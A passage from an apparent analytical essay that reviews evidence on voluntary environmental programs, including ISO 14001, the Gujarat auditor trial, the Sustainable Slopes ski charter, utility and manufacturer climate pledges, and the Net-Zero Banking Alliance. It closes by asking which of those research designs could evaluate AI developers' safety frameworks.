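Better studies compared certified and uncertified plants over time. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006) used data on thousands of US manufacturing plants and reached the same conclusion. It also found that ISO 14001 had attracted plants that already performed better. Toffel contrasts these results with those of earlier programs that lacked independent verification, and suggests that verification explains the difference.

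King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, came to a different conclusion by separating two decisions that are easy to confuse. A plant can adopt a management system without telling anyone, and it can seek a certificate to prove to others that it has one. They studied 7,899 US plants and looked for signs of a working system in the Toxics Release Inventory, where plants report what led them to make changes that reduce waste. If a plant credited an internal audit or a formal scheme for employee suggestions, for example, they counted it as having a system. They then estimated, in simplified form,

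yᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = aᵢ + bₜ + ρyᵢₜ + γSᵢₜ + δCᵢₜ + controls + error

Here aᵢ and bₜ are plant and year effects, and y is the plant's environmental performance, measured by how much toxic waste it generates compared with similar plants. S equals 1 if the plant shows signs of a management system, and C equals 1 if it has the certificate. King and colleagues found that plants improved significantly after having a system (γ), but found no significant further improvement from the certificate (δ). They warn that most plants had held the certificate for only a short time, which makes any benefit hard to detect.

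This result may explain why certified plants did better in other studies. Suppose a management system cuts a plant's emissions by 6% a year and a certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified plants and 40% of other plants have a system, certified plants will cut their emissions by an average of 5.4% a year and the others by 2.4%. A study that looks only at certificates would find a benefit of 3 percentage points. King and colleagues make this point about Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate adopting a system from getting it certified.

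But a company may adopt a system because it wants the certificate. The improvement would then be due to the certificate, and an analysis that adjusts for the system would hide that effect. The two sets of results are compatible if companies often did this. King and colleagues think many companies had their systems before the certificate, and about 3,300 of the plants in their data showed signs of a system before 1995.

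Their measure of a system is also flawed. A plant counts as having a system only if it reports a change that could reduce waste. Any later fall in its waste may come from that change, which the plant might have made without a formal system.

The studies also disagree about which plants seek certification. King and colleagues found that certified plants performed worse than others in their industry, while Toffel found the opposite. The difference matters because dirty plants tend to improve faster even without certification. King and colleagues account for this by including each plant's current performance in their model.

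Their evidence on motives suggests that plants use ISO 14001 certification mainly to reassure customers. Plants were more likely to seek it if their likely buyers were far away, and there was some evidence that exporting had the same effect. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had announced that they would favor certified suppliers. Plants that supplied carmakers were more likely to be certified, but no more likely to show signs of a working management system.

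A certificate could still reduce pollution indirectly, by helping a regulator decide which plants to inspect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) found that plants that could comply cheaply were more likely to certify under Mexico's Clean Industry Program. The authorities seem to have used the certificate to screen plants, which led to more inspections and better targeting. If uncertified plants cleaned up as a result, comparing them with certified plants would miss that spillover.

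### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

The studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001 did not measure whether the auditors reported honestly. Auditors have a reason to report dishonestly, because the company they inspect usually chooses and pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when that arrangement changes. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and, unlike the other researchers in this field, could choose at random which plants got the new arrangement.

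A court order had required these audits since 1996. Highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and water discharges, and sent the results to the regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore could not have been taking all the required measurements.

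The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to be subject to the audit rule. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
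- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year they linked auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants that still hired their own auditors, to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% of plants were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

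Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher readings under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore came from the changed incentives, not from a more honest group of auditors.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported particle levels just below the limit for 39% of plants, but only 14% were in that range when the measurements were repeated.

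Pollution fell too. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They also had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the studies of Responsible Care. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe the auditor it was assigned. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford to do the work.

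Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a full audit cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the minimal work common under the old system, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. Many auditors would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the bonus for accuracy helped in the second year.

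### What to audit, and who should pay

The auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution that the law was meant to limit, whereas those in Responsible Care and ISO 14001 checked a company's procedures and could do so honestly and well while pollution stayed the same. Procedures may help, as King and colleagues' results suggest, but an auditor who checks only procedures gives a company little reason to make them effective. An audit meant to change conduct should measure that conduct or a result closely tied to it. A second inspector can also repeat a specific measurement and catch a dishonest auditor, which is much harder when the auditor is judging whether a management system is adequate.

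The company under audit should not choose the auditor or control the fee. Gujarat had already rotated audit firms and threatened to ban dishonest ones, but auditors still produced false reports when plants paid them directly. Companies could still pay for audits through a common fund. A trade association could collect the money, but it benefits when its members look good, so someone independent of it would need to assign the auditors and recheck their work.

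For honest reports to have an effect, someone must also act on them. In the year before the trial, the Gujarat regulator cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had the water or electricity cut off at about a tenth. Responsible Care's auditors report on companies whose association has never expelled a member. Even with honest auditors and good measurements, a company with a bad report might have had little to fear.

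This leaves three possible reasons certification did so little in Responsible Care: the auditors checked the wrong thing, they depended on their clients, or nobody punished bad results. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations. The Gujarat trial shows that audits without these weaknesses can reduce pollution, but plants there also could not legally refuse the audit. In a voluntary program, a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave, and companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave.

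## Ski resorts, trade associations and which firms join

A program's logo is useful to customers and regulators only if the firms that display it behave better than those that don't. Most economists who studied Responsible Care and 33/50 tried to control for the differences between members and other firms. Studies of ski resorts and of four trade associations examined those differences directly.

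### The Sustainable Slopes charter

About 90% of ski areas in the western United States are on public land leased from the US Forest Service, according to Jeff Berman, a campaigner quoted by the news site Trellis. In the late 1990s the Forest Service was revising its plans for the national forests. One proposal for Colorado's White River National Forest, home to Vail, Aspen and Breckenridge, would have barred ski areas from expanding. *Is greener whiter?* (Rivera 2011) describes Sustainable Slopes, the ski industry's environmental charter, as one of the ways the industry resisted such restrictions.

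The National Ski Areas Association, the industry's trade association, launched the charter in June 2000 with support from the Forest Service and the EPA. In Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry's Voluntary Environmental Program*, Geraldine Link of the association said that regulations "only help you avoid the worst", whereas a voluntary program could bring out the best. Resorts that signed endorsed a set of environmental principles, but they did not have to meet specific standards or let outsiders check their conduct, and they faced no sanctions for poor performance.

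Trellis' *Ski Resort Industry Climbs Toward Sustainability* reported that about 75% of the industry supported the charter. But only 178 resorts had signed by 2005, according to SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes*, and the association represented 332. Both figures could be right if the 75% is a share of business, which would mean the resorts that signed were larger than average.

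Even fewer resorts reported results. The association's 2004 annual report used data from 62 resorts, according to SAM Magazine's *Ski Areas Measure Environmental Conservation for 2003* (2004). Together they claimed to have cut carbon dioxide emissions by 322,020,059 pounds. Nearly half of the claimed cut came from reducing demand for transport. That saving is hard to measure to the nearest pound because it depends on how people would otherwise have traveled.

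### Members had lower grades

Rivera and De Leon examined which western ski areas joined Sustainable Slopes and how they performed in *Is Greener Whiter?* (2004). They measured performance with 2001 and 2002 scorecard data from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups that grades resorts from A to F. They said they used this data because no other third-party information was available, according to SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004).

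Rivera and De Leon first modeled which resorts joined, then used the result to correct for selection bias, much as Khanna and Damon did for 33/50. Resorts were more likely to join if they faced closer federal oversight or stronger environmental demands from state agencies, local environmental groups and public opinion. Members tended to have lower environmental grades than non-members, and Rivera and De Leon concluded that members were free riding.

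Because of their timing, the grades are better evidence about which resorts joined than about what the program did. They date from the program's first two years, and later versions of the scorecard gave most weight to a resort's expansion over the previous five years. If the early versions covered as long a period, the grades mostly reflect decisions that resorts made before the charter existed.

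The correction for selection bias may also be incomplete. It works best with a valid instrumental variable, and the pressures that Rivera and De Leon identified are poor candidates. For example, a resort that plans to build in a forest will attract attention from federal officials and local campaigners. That attention gives it a reason to sign the charter, and the plan also lowers its grade. Members would therefore have lower grades even if none had joined in bad faith.

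*Is Greener Whiter Yet?* (2006), a follow-up study by Rivera, De Leon and Koerber, covered the program's first five years and found no significant evidence that members did better than other resorts overall, or in managing expansion, pollution or wildlife habitat. Members did better only in conserving natural resources. The industry's annual report had a similar emphasis, focusing on issues such as recycling and energy saving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In certain surveys on ski resorts, it's not easy being green*. The charter may have encouraged that work, or resorts that already did it may have been more willing to sign. The one favorable result could also be due to chance, because the study compared resorts in four separate categories.

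### What the scorecard rewards

A resort gets a good grade mainly by not expanding. When the coalition graded 76 resorts, expansion over the previous five years determined 70% of each grade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ski resorts barely make eco grade*. A resort with full marks for everything else and none for expansion would score 30 out of 100. In a later year, Copper Mountain in Colorado came last with 31.9, an F. The coalition's research director attributed almost all of that low score to new terrain and real estate development, NBC Bay Area's *Squaw Makes Top 5 Ski Resort List* reports.

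The coalition justified this weighting by arguing that resorts were clearing forest to take customers from each other. *Outside* reports that visits to ski areas had stayed roughly flat since the mid-1980s while skiable land had grown by around 140%. Berman, who wrote the scorecard, called this competition an arms race and told The Christian Science Monitor ("Conservationists' newest foe") that he wanted to show which resorts stayed out of it.

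News & Review's *Grading the slopes* explains that the scorecard's grades reflect a resort's current policies and ignore the harm it has done since it opened. A resort that cleared a mountainside decades ago and has built nothing since can therefore outscore a small one that has just added its first new run in years. Expanding onto land that is already disturbed generally does not lower a resort's score, according to First Tracks Online.

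Ski companies complained that the scorecard ignored their work on energy, waste and water. This criticism of the 2004 study is partly fair, because the charter did little to restrain expansion. High Country News' *Ski areas' green image not backed by action* reports that watchdog groups considered this the charter's biggest shortcoming. A member could therefore get a low grade without breaking its promises. Low grades still show that the charter's logo was a poor guide for skiers who cared about forests.

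Even with better weights, a campaign group's rating would also differ from measured pollution in its exposure to graders' opinions. Factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory in pounds, under the same rules whether or not they belong to a voluntary program. The coalition's graders, however, could know which resorts had signed the charter, and they might have judged those resorts more harshly if they considered the charter greenwashing. Ratings of AI developers by academics or campaign groups can have the same weakness.

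Graders also know more about some resorts than others. The coalition sometimes used freedom of information requests to investigate resorts, and there are probably more government records about resorts on federal land. Kirkwood, in California, lost its B because the coalition had received new information, so a grade can fall without any change in conduct. If resorts under close federal oversight were both more likely to join and easier to investigate, members would look worse than they were.

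However, no register like the TRI records the loss of forest and wetland at ski resorts, so researchers had little to use besides grades. Bob Sachs, an EPA researcher, suggested that the charter require inventories of habitat, species, forests and wetlands. Researchers could then have compared the acres lost at member and non-member resorts without relying on grades.

### Why an unchecked badge attracts dirty firms

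According to the National Ski Areas Association's *Sustainable Slopes*, more than 200 ski areas have now endorsed the program, which gives them artwork to display. An invented example shows why a badge like this can appeal most to the firms that deserve it least.

Suppose a badge costs $20,000 a year and outsiders cannot check what it means. Without it, protests, lawsuits and lost customers cost a clean firm $50,000 a year and a dirty firm $200,000. The badge halves those losses. The clean firm saves $25,000, or $5,000 after the fee, and the dirty firm saves $100,000, or $80,000 after the fee. If the fee rose to $30,000, the clean firm would drop out and the dirty one would stay.

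The dirty firm could instead clean up for $100,000 a year, which would reduce its losses to those of the clean firm. Its yearly costs would be:

| What the dirty firm does | Losses | Fee | Clean-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays dirty and does not join | $200,000 | – | – | $200,000 |
| Cleans up and does not join | $50,000 | – | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Cleans up and joins | $25,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $145,000 |
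| Stays dirty and joins, with no checks | $100,000 | $20,000 | – | $120,000 |
| Stays dirty and joins, with a 50% chance of expulsion | $200,000 | $20,000 | – | $220,000 |

Without the program, the firm would clean up, because cleaning up would cost it $150,000 and staying dirty would cost it $200,000. Once it can get a badge without being checked, its cheapest choice is to join and keep polluting. The program then attracts a bad member and also increases pollution.

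In the last row, the program reviews its members and has a 50% chance of catching and expelling the dirty firm. An expelled firm loses the badge's protection and another $100,000 from bad publicity. The dirty firm therefore loses $300,000 if it is caught and $100,000 if it is not, or $200,000 on average. It now does best to clean up and join. If it could not clean up, it would stay out.

Expulsion does not have to be likely to have this effect. If *p* is the chance of expulsion, joining without cleaning up costs a firm an average of $120,000 + $200,000 × *p*. Cleaning up and joining costs $145,000, which is less once *p* exceeds one in eight. If the association keeps the names of expelled firms secret, they get no bad publicity, so the chance has to exceed one in four.

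The example assumes that outsiders keep trusting the badge. If they learn that dirty firms hold it, the badge loses its value, and clean firms may avoid it even if it is free. Lenox calls firms that improve on their own without joining "loners". He suggests that joining Responsible Care could have damaged the reputation of small, clean, ambitious companies, partly because some Wall Street analysts thought its members were too conservatively managed.

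### Four trade association programs

Lenox and Nash tested this reasoning in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), which compared four trade association programs using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary, firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling noncompliant members, and the less successful programs had no such history. Lenox presents expulsion as a speculative explanation for the difference.

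Responsible Care is almost certainly a program that attracted dirtier firms, since King and Lenox had already found that pattern there. The four programs were probably the ones that Nash compares in her own survey of industry codes:

| Program | Industry | Required for association members? | Outside checks around 2000 | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical manufacturing | Yes | Optional | Disclosure to other members |
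| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distribution | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forestry and paper | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Textiles | No, about a third took part | None | Peer pressure at most |

The chemical distributors' association suspended or expelled members that did not meet its requirements. In 1992 it suspended several companies that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. After voting in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more for refusing them.

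All twelve were expelled for refusing a check rather than failing one. By April 2000, auditors had completed more than 120 checks and found three companies that needed a second one, which had a year to correct their problems. Expelling only the firms that refuse may still keep out bad performers, because a firm with a lot to hide has the most reason to refuse. But a small, careful distributor might also refuse because of the cost. The association keeps the twelve names secret, so outsiders cannot find out which kind of firm they were.

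A trade association that expels members loses their fees and their support for its lobbying. The distributors had an unusual reason to accept this loss. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to audit their distributors, and each manufacturer did so differently. The distributors wanted a single audit that every manufacturer would accept. A distributor outside the distributors' program therefore risked losing business, whereas a manufacturer that left Responsible Care faced less risk of losing customers.

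### How much four programs can show

A sample of more than 4,000 firms can show fairly precisely which firms join each program, but it is much less useful for explaining why the programs differ, because it covers only four programs.

Suppose two of the four programs expel members, as Nash's comparison indicates, and expulsion has no effect on who joins. There would still be a one in three chance that the program with the dirtier firms does not expel members and the program with the cleaner firms does. The chance of a perfect split, with cleaner firms in both expelling programs and dirtier firms in the other two, would be one in six. With eight programs, four of which expelled members, the chance of a perfect split would be one in 70.

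The programs differed in other ways that could affect who joined. Three were compulsory for association members. Textile companies could choose whether to join, and those that did tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. Those customers could have influenced which firms joined, whatever sanctions the program had.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. An association whose members already pollute little can adopt an expulsion rule more easily than one with many heavy polluters, because few of its members expect to be expelled.

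Sustainable Slopes fits the pattern, since it had no sanctions and its members had lower grades. But it adds only one more program, with a less reliable measure of performance. A better test would follow one program before and after it started expelling members, and compare the firms that left with those that stayed. The distributors' 1998 decision would have been a good opportunity for this if the association had published the names.

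Expulsion may improve a program's membership without reducing pollution. An expelled distributor could stay in business and handle its chemicals as before, but without an auditor. The remaining members would look better on average even though no company had changed its practices. To find out whether expulsion helps the environment, researchers would have to track the expelled firms too.

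## Climate pledges by utilities, manufacturers and banks

Most carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, which companies pay for, so they have a reason to use less of it even without a climate program. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, argue that a voluntary climate program therefore has less to achieve than one for toxic waste, which companies could long ignore at no cost. The US government nevertheless relied on voluntary climate programs in the 1990s, after Congress rejected a tax on energy.

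### Electric utilities in Climate Challenge

Electricity generation produced about 40% of US carbon dioxide emissions in 1998. In April 1994 the Department of Energy and the utilities' trade associations agreed on a program called Climate Challenge, and individual utilities signed their own agreements from 1995 onward. Each utility chose its own pledge for 2000. It could promise to cut its total emissions or its emissions per kilowatt-hour, or just to finance a single project or contribute to an industry initiative. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their goals and could leave at any time.

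Utilities joined largely to avoid regulation. The department said openly that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation". It also suggested that if Congress did limit emissions, utilities might get credit for earlier cuts.

In October 1996 the department announced that members had committed to cut, avoid or absorb more than 44 million metric tons of carbon by 2000, almost half of what the United States had pledged internationally. *Climate challenge program*, a paper by an author at the utility American Electric Power, described the program as successful. The environmental group NRDC objected that the industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen 20% between 1990 and 1999. Neither argument shows whether the program worked, because neither compares the outcome with what would have happened without it.

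*Voluntary behavior by electric utilities* (Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider 2000) was the first study to compare members with non-members. It covered the largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997. Members did not cut their emissions significantly more than other utilities. Emissions fell less at the utilities that the model predicted would promise the largest cuts. But the study was small and covered only the program's first two years.

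### Early and late joiners

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities through 2000. They classified utilities that signed at a public ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore in March 1995 as early joiners, and those that signed between the end of 1995 and 1998 as late joiners. The early joiners had spent more than a year negotiating the program's terms.

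Early and late joiners had different reasons to join. Early joiners came from states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental bills. These utilities also spent more on dealing with regulators and were more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the biggest sellers in their state. Late joiners faced no more political pressure than the utilities that stayed out, and they had invested less in air pollution controls than either those utilities or the early joiners.

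Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that late joiners wanted to be associated with the cleaner companies already in the program. Staying out had also become risky. In late 1995 a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Once the department had announced its 44 million tons, a utility could expect the program to look successful even if it contributed nothing.

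To estimate the program's effect, they first predicted each utility's probability of joining early, joining late or staying out. They then tested whether these probabilities explained its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000:

| Group | Utilities | Estimated difference from non-members (tons per megawatt-hour) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 |
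| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | 0.223 |

Only the estimate for early joiners is statistically significant, much as in Bi and Khanna's study of 33/50. But it is too large to be an effect of the program. The estimated reduction of 0.486 tons per megawatt-hour would be 70% of the national average of 0.69. Even a utility that replaced all its coal plants with gas would cut its emissions per megawatt-hour by only about half. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report the reduction as 14.1%, which is the 70% divided by five years.

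More likely, many early joiners were cleaner to begin with. The model compares levels of emissions without including fixed effects or a utility's emissions before the program. It adjusts for the share of electricity from fossil fuels but not for whether the fuel was coal or gas. It also uses a utility's operating efficiency to help predict joining, but efficiency could affect how much fuel the utility burned per megawatt-hour regardless of any pledge. The study is therefore better evidence about which utilities joined early than about what they did afterward.

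The result for all members is also only weak evidence that the program failed, because the 95% interval is wide. It runs from −0.35 to +0.24 tons, which is from a cut equal to half the national average to an increase equal to a third of it.

A later draft, *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Heo, Krutilla and Good, 2009), gives a much more precise estimate. It followed 358 power plants from 1990 to 2006 and used plant fixed effects. During the program, members' emissions per megawatt-hour were 44 pounds lower than expected, about 2% of the average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval excludes a cut of more than about 5%. After the program ended, the difference grew to 67 pounds, or 3%, and became significant.

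This delay could mean that investments made under the program took years to have an effect. Heo and colleagues also mention growing public concern about global warming, which may have put more pressure on members than on other utilities.

They conclude that members' total emissions rose, but their own coefficients do not support this for a typical plant. In their model, the effect of membership on the logarithm of emissions depends on how much electricity the plant generates:

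effect during the program = 0.166 − 0.013 × log(megawatt-hours generated)

The 0.166 alone would apply to a plant that generated one megawatt-hour a year. The logarithm of annual generation averaged 13.76 for member plants, which gives an effect of −0.013, or a cut of about 1%. The same calculation for the years after the program gives almost exactly zero.

Both studies measured emissions at power plants, so they would miss some of what utilities promised, such as planting trees or helping customers use less electricity.

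### Manufacturers in Climate Wise and 1605(b)

The EPA ran Climate Wise, a program for other industries, from 1993 until about 2000. Each company estimated its emissions in a base year of its choice, listed the steps it would take and set a goal for 2000. The EPA offered free advice by phone and held a yearly event to honor the best performers. The Department of Energy's 1605(b) program, named after a section of a 1992 law, was less demanding. It was a public register where companies could record reductions they had made.

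*The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2011) evaluated both programs using confidential records from the US Census Bureau. The bureau records how much individual plants spend on fuel and electricity, whether or not they belong to a program. The public never sees these figures, so a company has no obvious reason to misreport them to look greener.

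According to the 2007 version of the study, the three economists were able to link 377 Climate Wise participants and 83 of the companies and plants in the 1605(b) register to census records. Because many participants were large companies, these accounted for 2,311 and 1,791 plants, respectively.

Morgenstern and colleagues first tried to correct for selection bias by modeling which plants joined Climate Wise. Their instrumental variables were the distance to the nearest EPA regional office and local membership in an environmental group, but neither predicted joining well. The resulting estimates ranged from a 76% cut in electricity spending to an 82% increase, depending on the year a plant joined. They distrusted these figures and relied on matching instead.

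They matched plants on propensity scores, estimated from sales, energy spending, growth, industry and region. They then compared the percentage change in each pair's spending from the year before the participant joined to one, two and three years later. Pizer and colleagues report these results:

| Program | Spending on fuel | Spending on electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise | Virtually no evidence of an effect | 3–5% increase, gone after two years |
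| 1605(b) | Virtually no evidence of an effect | 4–8% decrease, lasting at least three years |

They conclude that any reductions were no more than 10% and probably less than 5%.

Even the small effects in the table are uncertain. In the 2007 version, 6 of the 36 median estimates for electricity were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Oddly, a register also did better than a program with goals and technical help. Most companies in the register also belonged to other voluntary programs, so the savings may have come from those programs.

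The increase under Climate Wise has two plausible explanations. Some plants may have cut their own emissions by replacing fuel with electricity, which moves the emissions to a power station. Fast-growing plants were also more likely to join, and the matching may not have fully accounted for the extra power they use as they grow.

Energy spending also does not capture some emission reductions. A plant that switches from coal to gas may emit less carbon dioxide but spend as much as before. Some of the largest cuts in other greenhouse gases reportedly came from chemical companies that released less nitrous oxide, and those cuts would not show up in an energy bill.

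Company-wide membership may also hide savings. More than nine tenths of the Climate Wise plants were in the sample because their parent company had joined, and the company may have acted at only a few of them. Bi and Khanna found that counting every plant this way shrank their estimate of 33/50's effect. The problem is worse for Climate Wise because Morgenstern and colleagues preferred medians. If fewer than half the plants did anything, the median would show little effect however much those plants saved.

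### Reported reductions and actual emissions

Utilities were the largest group in the 1605(b) register. Companies could report on the whole organization or on single projects. They could measure a reduction against a past year or against an estimate of emissions without the project. They could also choose to count total emissions or emissions per unit of output.

Suppose a utility emits 20 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. It upgrades an old boiler, which saves 0.5 million tons, and opens a new coal unit that emits 3 million. Its total rises to 22.5 million tons, but it can register the boiler upgrade as a project that cut emissions by 0.5 million. The entry is accurate, but anyone who reads only the register will think the utility is polluting less.

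The reported reductions soon became large. For 1998, 187 organizations reported that 1,507 projects had reduced or offset 212 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions, about 3.2% of the US total, according to ES Magazine's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Emission Reductions Continue to Rise*.

*Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the emissions reductions that companies reported to a voluntary register with their actual emissions. It found that these companies disclosed selectively, which allowed them to report reductions while their emissions increased. Companies outside the register reduced their emissions.

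Joining the register did not necessarily make companies pollute more. An early version of the study, which Morgenstern and colleagues summarize, covered electric utilities and found that participants were larger than other utilities and that their emissions were already higher and rising faster. Participation had no measurable effect on their carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output). Most likely, growing utilities joined because they had the most to explain to regulators and the public, and so were the most eager to report good news.

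An evaluation based on the register would have found that the program worked. Every participant could show a reduction, while companies that reported nothing would have shown none, even if their emissions had fallen. Kim and Lyon could detect the difference only because they had emissions figures that did not depend on what companies chose to report.

The government tightened the register's rules in 2006. President George W. Bush had wanted to make the register rigorous enough for companies to earn credits they could use under a future climate law. The Department of Energy has since proposed to drop the requirements for certification and independent verification, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI comments on repealing DOE’s 1605(b) Regulations*. The institute, which opposes such a law, supports the proposal.

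### Banks' net-zero commitments

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, was a pledge by a small number of very large companies. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets. At its height it had nearly 150 banks with more than $75 trillion in assets, according to Trellis.

A bank's own offices emit little, so its climate pledge matters only if it changes what borrowers do. The bank can divest, which means lending less to polluting companies, or it can keep lending and press those companies to clean up, which banks call engagement. A bank that has not divested can always say that it is engaging, so a fair test of the pledge has to cover both.

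Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested both with official European credit registers, which record lending by individual banks to individual companies. The first version of the study covered all bank lending in 19 countries. The largest banks and those that already lent most to high-polluting industries were more likely to make a commitment. Banks that made a commitment got a better ESG rating, which investors use to judge environmental and social conduct.

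In that version, Sastry and colleagues found that committed banks reduced lending to the industries they had targeted, but their lending and interest rates changed no differently from those of banks without a commitment. A bank could therefore truthfully say it had cut loans to polluters after joining, even though the pledge had made no difference.

Records of individual loans also help researchers tell why a steelmaker borrows less from a committed bank. The bank may have chosen to lend less, or the steelmaker may have needed less money. If the steelmaker also borrows from an uncommitted bank, researchers can compare the two loans. A drop in the steelmaker's need for money should reduce both, while the committed bank's decision to lend less should reduce only its own loan.

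The later version, from April 2024, found no evidence of either divestment or engagement. Committed banks neither reduced the supply of credit to the industries they had targeted nor financed more renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than others to set targets for cutting emissions, and did not cut their verified emissions more.

Sastry and colleagues say their estimates rule out even moderate effects. This makes their result more informative than Delmas and Montes-Sancho's finding for all members of Climate Challenge, which was consistent with anything from a large cut to a large increase.

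The study could still have missed some effects. It appeared when the alliance was only about three years old, and a borrower may need longer than that to rebuild a steelworks. The alliance may also have influenced banks that never joined, for example by making climate targets normal in the industry. But that spillover would have to be almost as strong as the effect on members to hide a large benefit.

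The economist Omar Rachedi discussed the study at a Bank of Spain conference in June 2025. In his slides, *Business as Usual* (Rachedi, 2025), he sums up the pledges as roughly equivalent to greenwashing. The better ESG ratings support him to some extent, since banks improved their reputations without measurably changing their lending. But some banks may have meant their pledges and then found that keeping them would mean losing good customers. The lending data cannot distinguish these banks from ones that never intended to change.

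### The end of the alliance

Banks began to leave the alliance as membership became a political liability. Sustainable Investor reports that the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's rules, including the requirement to follow the Paris climate agreement. The alliance closed in October 2025. AI developers can also revise their frameworks, and each can do so without a vote by other developers.

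The exits show that the drawbacks of membership had come to outweigh the benefits for these banks, but not whether the pledge had ever changed their lending. A bank might leave because the pledge was forcing it to turn down profitable loans, or because the pledge had never affected its loans and membership brought only political trouble. The second explanation fits Sastry and colleagues' results better, but their study compares banks on average, so a few members may have changed their lending.

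The banks' lending after they left would be better evidence. If the pledge had restrained them, their lending to polluting companies should have risen compared with lending by banks that stayed. Even a rise would not be conclusive, because the political change that discouraged membership may also have made fossil fuel projects more attractive, especially to the banks most likely to leave. Comparing loans from different banks to the same borrower would remove much of that problem. If lending did not change, the pledge may have had no effect, or the banks may have kept their own climate targets after leaving.

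Researchers could also use the closure as a test, because it ended membership for all the remaining banks on a date that no single bank chose. They could compare these banks with those that had never joined, before and after October 2025. But if members had already stopped following the rules by the time they voted to loosen them, the comparison would start too late to detect the pledge's effect.

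## Which of these research designs can be used on AI safety frameworks

Bi and Khanna's study of the 33/50 program covered 12,463 plants, most of which had made no commitment to the program. A study of AI safety frameworks can cover only about a dozen developers, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) reports that all the major ones have published a framework. Most of the designs that environmental economists used cannot work under these conditions, at least in their usual form. There seems to be no published estimate of how a framework changes what a developer does.

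### Developers without a framework

Matching and difference-in-differences both need developers that have no framework but otherwise resemble those that do. At least eight of the 20 companies that had agreed to publish a framework had not done so by December 2025. But if Zhu is right, none of them is a major developer of frontier models, the most capable kind. A company that trains weaker models has fewer dangerous capabilities to test for, so its conduct is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have done without a framework.

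Frameworks also differ too much to count as a single program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they vary in how often developers must test their models and in what happens if a test shows that a model is dangerous. Some frameworks include deleting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a response, while others include only a pause in development.

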